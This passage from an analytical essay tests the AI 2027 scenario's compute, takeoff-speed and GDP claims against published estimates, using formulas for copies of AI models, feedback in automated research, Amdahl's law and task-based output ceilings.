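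But the chips also have to perform the operations. The table below applies the copies formula to Dean's figures for each quarter of 2027. The last two columns show what percentage of the chips' peak rate the copies would need. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The 4-bit column uses four times that rate, on the assumption that each halving of the number of bits doubles it.

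| Quarter | Chips for copies (H100e) | Parameters | Copies | Tokens a second each | Needed at 16 bits | Needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 345% | 86% |
| Second | 600,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 387% | 97% |
| Third | 800,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 225% | 56% |
| Fourth | 1 million | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 103% | 26% |

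Utilisation above 100% is impossible, and 86% or 97% is far above what companies achieve. Dean estimates that OpenAI's public services reached about 10% in 2024, though a company could use its chips more efficiently for an internal AI workforce that runs around the clock.

The figures in the story also require more compute than OpenBrain has. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that humans think at 10 words a second, so 200,000 copies of Agent-3 running at 30 times that speed produce 60 million words a second. Counting one token per word, which is generous, OpenBrain needs $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second. Its 400,000 chips deliver $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ at 16 bits and 30% utilisation, enough for 20,000 copies. For September, the same calculation gives 48,000 copies of Agent-4 instead of the story's 300,000, if Agent-4 has the 5 trillion parameters that Dean expects for that quarter.

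Two changes to the assumptions would make the claim easier to support. OpenBrain could run Agent-3 on 4-bit numbers, as Dean assumed when he calculated memory, but it would still need 75% utilisation. Most of the model could also be inactive at each step. Dean counts parameters in "dense-equivalent" terms, meaning that the model takes as much compute to run as an ordinary model of that size, and in one of his examples a model with 10 trillion dense-equivalent parameters has only 2.5 trillion active. With 2.5 trillion active parameters, the March workforce needs 19% of the chips' peak at 4 bits, which is plausible. Elsewhere, however, he says that the model has roughly 10 trillion active parameters.

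The 200,000 copies are possible if Agent-3 is sparse and runs at low precision, but the story leaves out these details. If Agent-3 is dense and runs at 16 bits, the copies would take about 60% of OpenBrain's compute instead of 6%, and the company would have to give up most of its training or experiments to run them.

### The forecast against figures from 2026

Dean made his forecast in April 2025, so part of it can now be checked. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Some were not yet installed, so about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Dean's 18 million is close to these figures. A gap of 10% means little because the two counts use slightly different definitions. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is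 used* (2026) compares chips by their 8-bit operations, while Dean uses an index of processing performance.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while Dean had it growing 2.1 times. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes another Epoch AI estimate, reports growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Dean's rate of 2.25 is below that range, but his total for 2025 is nearly right because he started from a higher one. If the stock grows two to three times in 2026, which Epoch AI considers likely given the growth in spending, it will end the year at 40 to 60 million H100e. Dean has 40 million, so the scenario's supply of chips is, if anything, too low.

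Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) can also be used to check the leading company's compute. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Dean's forecast implies 1.6 million for that winter. The story gives OpenBrain 2.5 million in late 2025, which is above the interval, but its figure for the power they draw, 2 GW, is close to the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore overestimated how many H100e each gigawatt would power.

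The money is harder to compare, because hardly any of it comes from audited accounts.

| Quantity | AI 2027 and its forecast | Reported or estimated | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | 16 billion dollars | 16 billion (OpenAI) | Press reports, unaudited |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | 40 billion | About 50 billion (OpenAI) | Testimony by its president, a plan |
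| World spending on AI chips and datacentres, 2026 | 600 billion | Approaching 1 trillion a year | Epoch AI's estimate, unaudited |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | 35 billion in the story, 45 billion in the forecast | 30 billion a year at the end of March, nearly 45 billion by May (Anthropic) | Run rates, unaudited |

Dividing spending by the quantity of compute gives a price, which helps check both figures. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily over 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e, so 16 billion dollars comes to nearly 18,000 dollars per H100e for the year. If that price falls by a factor of 1.4, the yearly improvement Dean expected, 50 billion dollars buys an average of 3.9 million H100e in 2026. Dean's figure is 4 million, so OpenAI would get about the quantity he forecast but spend about a quarter more. But Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of chips has risen by about 30% this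 year. If OpenAI pays the same per H100e as in 2025, 50 billion dollars buys an average of 2.8 million.

AI 2027 also gives "global AI capex" of 1 trillion dollars for 2026. According to the label beneath it, this is the cost of all the compute in operation, which companies built up over several years. Epoch AI's estimate measures spending in a single year, so it isn't comparable, even though the two figures appear to match. The comparable figure is Dean's 600 billion dollars, and actual spending is well above that. Spending is nearly 1% of gross world product, so it may not be able to grow at this pace for long. Dean extrapolated spending from trends, whereas in some models companies choose it based on the revenue they expect.

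Revenue needs similar care because a run rate scales the latest month's or quarter's revenue up to a year, so for a growing company it exceeds what the company takes in that year. Dean expects the leading company to reach a run rate of 50 billion dollars by the end of 2026. If its run rate triples during the year, it takes in about 30 billion dollars, which is closer to the story's 35 billion than to the 45 billion in his table.

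Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than this. Even if its run rate stayed at 45 billion dollars from May onwards, it would take in roughly 37 billion dollars over 2026, more than OpenBrain does in the story. But Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, about 1.2 million H100e, so a tester who gave OpenBrain OpenAI's chips and Anthropic's revenue would be describing a company that doesn't exist.

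### Counting the same thing twice

Most accounting errors in scenarios come from counting the same quantity twice. For example, chips that are training a model can't serve customers at the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that OpenBrain's datacentres of late 2025 could train a model with $10^{28}$ operations in 150 days. With 2.5 million H100e, that requires every chip to work on the run at 31% utilisation. If training gets 40% of the chips, as Dean assumes for 2025 and 2026, the run takes just over a year. AI 2027 avoids the error because it presents the run as something OpenBrain could do, and the model the company actually trains, Agent-1, uses $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations. But a modeller who took the larger run as an input and also let the company earn its full revenue during those 150 days would count most of the chips twice.

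Rented chips cause similar confusion because they can be counted twice, once for the owner and once for the developer that uses them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the five leading developers probably used a little under half of it. These shares overlap because Anthropic and OpenAI rent from the owners, and two of the developers are part of Google and Meta. To avoid double counting, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) excludes chips that Google rents to Anthropic from the total for Google's own AI lab.

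Some double counting shows up only when a modeller adds up the whole industry. Epoch AI first projected the cost of the largest training run in each year, then checked what all the other runs would need. In its median projection, all training runs together used about five times as much compute as the largest one. The power needed for all these runs in 2030 looked unreasonably high, so Epoch AI cut its projected hardware cost for that year's largest run from about 300 billion dollars to 200 billion. When adding up the total cost, charging each model the full purchase price of its chips counts the same hardware repeatedly, because one set of chips can train several models.

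Efficiency improvements are the easiest thing to count twice, because another number often already includes them. An H100-equivalent (H100e) includes improvements in chips, so multiplying Dean's 100 million H100e by his 1.35 a year would overstate compute by a factor of 2.5 over three years. Algorithmic gains can already be included in the size of the model. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the compute for running copies grows 2.5 times and the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, so by the copies formula OpenBrain can produce 12.5 times as many tokens a second. The fivefold shrinkage is an algorithmic gain, so a modeller who multiplies by five again for "better algorithms" counts it twice and gets a workforce 62.5 times as large. The later model is also more capable, which a modeller can count separately as an increase in the quality of each copy's work, but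 only with evidence beyond the smaller number of parameters.

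## Checking how fast automated AI research can go

Growth in the number of chips accounts for little of the rapid AI progress at the end of AI 2027. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4 times a year, but the forecast behind the story's last nine months leaves out growth in training compute and relies on better software alone to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. AI 2027's research summary estimates that this step takes about one year. Testing that claim requires a model in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems.

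### The feedback equation

When a company improves its algorithms, the same chips can run more copies of its AI, and those copies can look for the next improvement. But the software also gets harder to improve. The semi-endogenous growth model describes this contest, here with an exponent added for research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-b}R^{l}$$

where $A$ is the level of the software, meaning how much work a given chip can do with it, and $R$ is the amount of research under way. The exponent $b$, written $\beta$ earlier, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent $l$ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. At $l = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at $l = 0.5$ only 1.4 times as fast. The ratio $r = l/b$ is the return to software research, or how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

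While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as the company hires. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, $R$ rises with $A$, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Replacing $R$ with $A$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+l-b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{l-b}$$

As the software improves, its growth rate rises only if $l$ exceeds $b$, that is, if $r$ exceeds 1. If $r$ is exactly 1, the software improves exponentially. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research and there is more and more of it.

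Suppose $l = 1$, the first doubling of the software takes three months, and the company needs ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling's length relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 43 months | 160 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
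| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |

Fitting all ten doublings into a year requires an $r$ of about 1.6, or an $r$ of 1.2 if the first doubling takes less than two months. If a scenario gives only the dates, readers can't tell which of these its author believes.

### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) started with milestones instead of this equation. They estimated how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then ran a simulation in which the AI R&D progress multiplier rises from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.

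The milestones have fairly exact definitions. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as many doublings ahead of the company's best researcher as that person is ahead of the median one. Artificial superintelligence meets a similar standard in every mental task.

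| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Median forecast | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of none | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
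| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | | 2,000 |

The human-only times add up to 118 years, which the multipliers compress into about one. If the multiplier rises exponentially from $m_0$ to $m_1$ as the work proceeds, a gap of $H$ human-only years takes

$$H \times \frac{1/m_0 - 1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

years. For the 95 years before superintelligence this gives 0.16 years, or two months, the same as their simulation. The forecast also agrees reasonably well with the story. If the story's multipliers rise smoothly, the 32 months of human-paced work calculated earlier for March to August become about 52, while the forecast has 48.

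How the multipliers were estimated matters more. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed coding would become about 100 times faster, then listed ways a research team could exploit this, such as giving all its chips to one urgent project or stopping failed experiments early. Multiplying the gains together gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same kind of list gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. They rejected that figure because it felt too high and chose 25, which was close to the results of two survey-based methods. They acknowledge that this casts some doubt on the 5 as well.

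There is even less evidence for the multiplier of 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. For the speedup from research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. A superintelligent researcher is two of these median-to-best gaps above the best human, so 25 is multiplied by $3.25^2$, or about 10, to give 250.

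In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The professional forecasters they consulted expected a slower start, with a median of about half a year from coder to superhuman researcher and a year from there to superintelligent researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 0.3 years for each step.

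### What the year requires of r

Kokotajlo and Lifland worked out the $r$ that their forecast implies. They estimate that when AI matches a median researcher, AI research will have accumulated about ten years of work at the 2025 pace, and that people would need five more years to reach the superhuman researcher. Going from 10 to 15 years of accumulated work is 0.58 of a doubling. Over the same stretch, the multiplier rises about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, so $r$ is about 4. If people needed ten more years, $r$ would be 2.3.

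The feedback equation shows how much depends on this. Let $S$ be cumulative research in human-only years. With AI doing the research, the multiplier grows in proportion to $S^r$. The forecast puts the superhuman coder at about $S = 11$ with a multiplier of 5, and superintelligence 118 years later at $S = 129$. The calendar time between them is

$$\int_{11}^{129} \frac{dS}{5\,(S/11)^{r}}$$

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists estimates of $r$ from the history of particular fields. Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, Davidson and Houlden studied computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill studied both vision and language models. The last column below shows the result of putting each central estimate into the integral.

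| Estimate by | Field | r (range) | Superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 6.7 years |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 5.0 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 4.3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 4.0 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 2.2 years |
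| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Judgement | About 4 | 9 months |

None of the central estimates of $r$ from past data makes the step take one year. At $r = 3.21$, the top of the range for language models, it takes almost exactly one year. So the data do not rule out AI 2027's one-year step, but it requires returns near the upper end of what anyone has measured. The longer times in the table are probably too short, because a lower $r$ also moves the milestones further apart. When Kokotajlo and Lifland lower $r$ from 4 to 2.3, the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher grows from 19 human-only years to 60.

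Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their high figure by pointing out that most estimates of $r$ only track how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. New algorithms can also do things the old ones could not do with any amount of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would not catch up with the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson already doubles his estimate of $r$ to allow for such gains, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is too little. They may be right, but nobody has measured these gains well, and their own figure of 4 comes from a guess about how many years people would need.

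### Steps that do not speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a reason to doubt large multipliers whatever $r$ is. If a share $p$ of a job goes $s$ times faster and the rest goes no faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a tenth of the work stays at its old pace, the overall speedup can't exceed 10-fold, however fast the rest becomes. For a 25-fold speedup, at most 4% of the work can stay at its old pace. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is 0.05%, or about one minute of a forty-hour week.

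By Amdahl's law, making coding 100 times faster speeds up research fivefold only if coding takes 81% of researchers' time. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't claim it takes that much, but they expect teams to organise research differently once coding takes almost no time. Their general reply to Amdahl's law is that it assumes people keep following the same steps. If an AI chose experiments that taught researchers three times as much, progress would triple even if the AI ran them no faster than people do.

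The reply is correct, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that choosing experiments well could eventually give at least a 1,000-fold advantage over the best people. They point to the gap between median and top researchers, which they measured at about a factor of three, and see no sign that ability levels off near the top. But their multiplier rises by a factor of 80 from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence, so the forecast extends a pattern seen among employees at a few companies far beyond the best of them.

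### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Research also needs chips to run experiments, and in a software-only takeoff the number of chips stays the same while the AI workforce grows. Suppose research input combines AI labour $L$ with compute for experiments $E$ as $R = L^{\theta}E^{1-\theta}$. Doubling labour alone multiplies research input by $2^{\theta}$. If $r$ measures returns to labour and compute together, progress accelerates only if $\theta r$ exceeds 1.

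Kokotajlo and Lifland's own figures suggest a value for $\theta$. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 40% for companies at the frontier, whose work uses more compute. Since 0.4 is about $10^{-0.4}$, the exponent on compute is 0.4 and $\theta$ is 0.6. This raises the threshold for $r$ from 1 to about 1.7. Among the central estimates based on past data, only the one for language models is above that threshold.

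That formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the true elasticity is lower, $\theta$ shrinks as AI workers multiply, and an acceleration that has begun will stall. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, and their estimates ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If ideas that work on small models also work on large ones, a company can test thousands of them with little compute, but if it has to test them near full size, the same chips allow fewer tests with every generation of models.

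There is some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency in early training has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 for small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms then stop helping once $A$ passes $T$, so a company that never adds chips cannot get past $T^2$. But a simpler explanation may be that companies expected to have more compute each year, so they looked for algorithms that work best at large scale. They might find other kinds if they stopped getting more chips.

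Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who have both written about AI growth for Epoch AI, are sceptical of a software-only explosion. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the two think $r$ is probably near or below 1 when experiments and data are counted as inputs, and that such an explosion would fade before efficiency had risen tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that their multipliers already account for scarce compute. In one of their calculations, researchers who work 30 times as fast make progress only 7 times as fast, because they have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking.

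Experiments could narrow this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, using AI workers to save money, and then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Acceleration without infinity

When $r$ is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, which is 10.2 months in the example with $r = 2$. Mathematicians call this a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. Most models make progress depend on a power of $A$, and any power above 1 produces a singularity. With $dA/dt = A\log A$ instead, growth eventually outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity.

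Ord also highlights the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to a better one that can take over its research. A singularity requires this time to shrink towards zero. If it stays fixed, capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is.

AI 2027 requires a lot of progress, but not an infinite amount, so this argument doesn't rule it out. The generation time still sets a limit that a tester can check. Dean puts the training run for Agent-4 at about four months. At that length, only two generations fit between March and December, and each would have to bring around 59 human-only years of progress. Otherwise, OpenBrain must cut its training runs to weeks or find ways to improve a model substantially without training a new one.

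### Capable or cheap

The feedback equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli considers this implausible and divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research it delivers per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no extra AI researchers. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

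Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing its annual growth (0.92) by the growth in research staff (0.86), both in logarithms, which gives 1.07. The estimate for capability starts from time horizons, the length of task that AI systems can complete, and from how long research tasks take people. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for humans, which gives a return of 3.45. The lower return for efficiency suggests that cheap AI labour is harder to get than capable AI.

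Tadepalli then drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The draws are more useful for showing how strongly the result depends on efficiency growth. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

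The model also weakens the argument from Amdahl's law. In the model, AI never automates all of the research, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share done by humans shrinks fast enough. Such an explosion may be slow, though. With an $r$ of 1.07, the ten doublings in the earlier example take 25 months, and AI 2027's path from coder to superintelligence takes five years.

### When chips can grow too

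Fixed compute is a simplification. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several connected research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if task automation advances fast enough.

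Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier essay that explains the same ideas without the mathematics, puts the odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration on its own at roughly 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. If a story fails the software test, its author can appeal to the chip loops instead, but factories take longer to build than algorithms take to install. Six years would be quick by ordinary standards, but it is much longer than the nine months in AI 2027.

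### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and his colleagues asked whether existing systems already meet the condition. They break the loop into three factors: the return to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better software. The product of the three has to exceed 1. They set the return at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

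For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, so the gain was about 9% per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$), well short of 15%. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

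The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, the return becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would pass. But they regard the fourfold gain as very likely too high. If the gain were twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, each point would be worth only 4%. Present systems therefore pass only if the highest estimates of both the return and the gain are correct.

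None of this refutes AI 2027, in which the loop becomes strong after a superhuman coder arrives, but it does limit how a scenario can describe the present. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that acceleration could stay narrow, with AI improving quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as optimising code, while its value to the wider economy lags.

### What companies report about automation

AI 2027 has a progress multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. The METR survey from that period found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With the exponent of 0.6 for labour, these gains imply progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, which puts the story's figure at the top of the range. Anthropic's fourfold gain would imply a multiplier of 2.3. These productivity gains are all people's impressions of their own work, which can be badly wrong. When METR timed experienced programmers in 2025, AI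 tools made them slower. AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has since released the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expects smaller speed-ups along the way.

Companies also report how much of the work AI does. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli writes that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by the time people spend on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and the company published only totals, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

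The share of work Claude does is also not the same as the speed-up it provides. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or lower, because checking its output takes time. The amount of code produced is not a direct measure of the speed-up either. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better algorithms.

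In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure is closer to what a modeller needs for the equation. If research inputs are rising that fast and algorithms improve only at their old rate, the return to research is falling. To tell whether this is happening, a modeller would need to know how large that share has become, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any company spends on running AI coders.

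## Checking whether the automated work yields the claimed GDP growth

Faster AI research raises GDP only if firms use the resulting systems and the work those systems do matters enough to the rest of the economy. A scenario that gives both the share of work AI does and the rate of economic growth may therefore be inconsistent. Economists check this with a task-based model, which treats the economy as a list of tasks that people or machines perform.

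Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the company's economic model, explains the idea using a nurse's job. AI might chart her patients' vital signs without her, which is automation, or help her draft discharge instructions, which is augmentation. But it can't bathe her patients. If AI takes over the charting, the ward gains those hours of her time, but it still can't take in more patients than its nurses can bathe.

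### A ceiling on output

The formula for total output resembles the earlier one for machines and workers, with many tasks in place of two inputs:

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\,di\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ done, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose people do all the tasks at first, with the workforce spread evenly across them, so that every $y_i$ is 1 and output is 1. AI then takes over a share $f$ of the tasks and can do any amount of them at no cost.

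If $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is negative, so the terms for the automated tasks shrink to zero as their amounts grow. Only the other $1-f$ tasks still limit output. If the displaced workers move to those tasks, each task gets $1/(1-f)$ times as many people as before, and output reaches

$$Y_{\max} = \left[(1-f)\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)} = (1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

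If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is 0.5, automating half of all tasks can raise output at most fourfold. For any $\sigma$ below 1, automating a share $f$ of tasks can multiply output by at most $(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If they stay unemployed, the ceiling is $(1-f)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which is only twofold in this example, so two-thirds of the fourfold ceiling's gain comes from moving them. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the first formula becomes $1/(1-f)$, which is Amdahl's law. At $\sigma = 1$ or above there is no ceiling, because enough output from the automated tasks can make up for any shortage of the others.

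A tester can turn the formula round. If a scenario has output growing $G$-fold, AI must have taken over at least

$$f = 1 - G^{-(1-\sigma)}$$

of all tasks. Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output by 13.8, and at an elasticity of 0.5 that takes about 73% of tasks.

| Growth a year, for ten years | Output multiplied by | Minimum share automated, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, workers don't move |
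|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 51% | 38% | 21% | 61% |
| 15% | 4.0 | 65% | 50% | 29% | 75% |
| 30% | 13.8 | 86% | 73% | 48% | 93% |
| 100% | 1,024 | 99.4% | 97% | 82% | 99.9% |

A real economy would need more automation than this, since AI is never free and firms take time to reorganise. A scenario with less automation than the table requires therefore fails under this model, but having enough doesn't rule out other problems with the scenario.

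In AI 2027's appendix, growth speeds up until output roughly triples every year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, one tripling requires automating at least 42% of tasks. If remote jobs make up a third of employment, automating all of them would raise output to at most 2.25 times its starting level. Even the first year of such growth therefore requires machines that do physical work, so AI 2027's GDP claim depends on its robots. The October 2027 figure is much easier to accept. By then AI does a quarter of remote jobs, or about 8% of all jobs, which would make output at most 19% higher than it would otherwise be.

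### What can lift the ceiling

The formula leaves out capital accumulation. It assumes that people doing the remaining tasks use only their labour, but a builder with a better crane can put up more houses. It also ignores the resources needed to build the machines that do the automated tasks. Capital can therefore push output above the formula's ceiling or keep it well below.

New ideas also raise productivity in the tasks humans still do, but at an ordinary pace they make little difference. If progress unrelated to AI adds 2% a year for ten years, AI has to supply an 11.3-fold increase instead of a 13.8-fold one, and the share of tasks it needs to automate falls from 73% to 70%. If a scenario fails by a wide margin, its author can defend it only by claiming that AI speeds up invention across the economy.

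New tasks can add products that nobody could have put on the original list, but they also give people work that AI hasn't taken over, which lowers $f$.

### Why economists with similar models disagree

A ceiling on output doesn't stop growth if automation keeps raising it. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can grow 30% a year for as long as AI takes over 12% of the remaining human tasks every year, even though the human share of the original tasks never reaches zero. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) used this mechanism to explain how economies could automate steadily for 150 years and still grow at a steady rate. In other versions of their model, AI also automates research, which can produce a singularity.

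In a later model by Korinek and Suh (2024), tasks differ in complexity and AI automates the simplest first. If there is a most complex task that people can do, AI eventually automates it, labour stops limiting growth and wages collapse. If there are enough tasks of ever greater complexity, people always have work and their wages can keep rising. The two versions may look identical while AI is still automating the easier tasks, so a scenario author can't use data from the early years to choose between them. Trammell and Korinek's framework for growth under transformative AI covers the use of AI both to make goods and to develop new technology, and combining the two produces the most extreme results.

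Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the arguments for and against explosive growth, one of the best-known, uses the same 30% threshold as Davidson's report. *The limits to explosive growth*, the Foundation for American Innovation's critique of both, notes the shared threshold and quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that people can't simply inflate the present economy thirtyfold because it would run out of the resources it now uses. Morris was talking about a century of growth at 3.5% a year. At 30% a year, the economy would grow thirtyfold in 13 years, and the world would have to find substitutes for those resources in that time.

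The opposing models emphasize weak links, meaning tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume an elasticity between tasks below 0.5. At 0.25, automating half of all tasks can raise output only 2.5-fold, compared with fourfold at 0.5. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano tells Mounk that AI may invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but each has to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. He still expects AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The limits on output don't measure this kind of delay, but a delay of several years is enough to invalidate a scenario with exact dates.

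Over time, weak links also drag growth towards the pace of the slowest product. A reviewer of Davidson's report, quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, notes that if productivity grows 100% a year in one product and 0% in another, overall growth eventually falls to zero. In the task model, suppose productivity doubles every year in half of all tasks and stays constant in the rest, with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move between tasks. Output then grows 37% in the first year, 30% in the second and 2.5% in the tenth. This economy meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth only narrowly and briefly. Claiming one year of growth above 30% is therefore a much weaker claim than claiming a decade.

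Evidence on the elasticity is thin. The value of 0.5 comes from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above it. With an elasticity above 1, there is no ceiling. Strictly speaking, the test result can therefore be "undetermined" even when a scenario clearly fails at 0.5.

### Three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute

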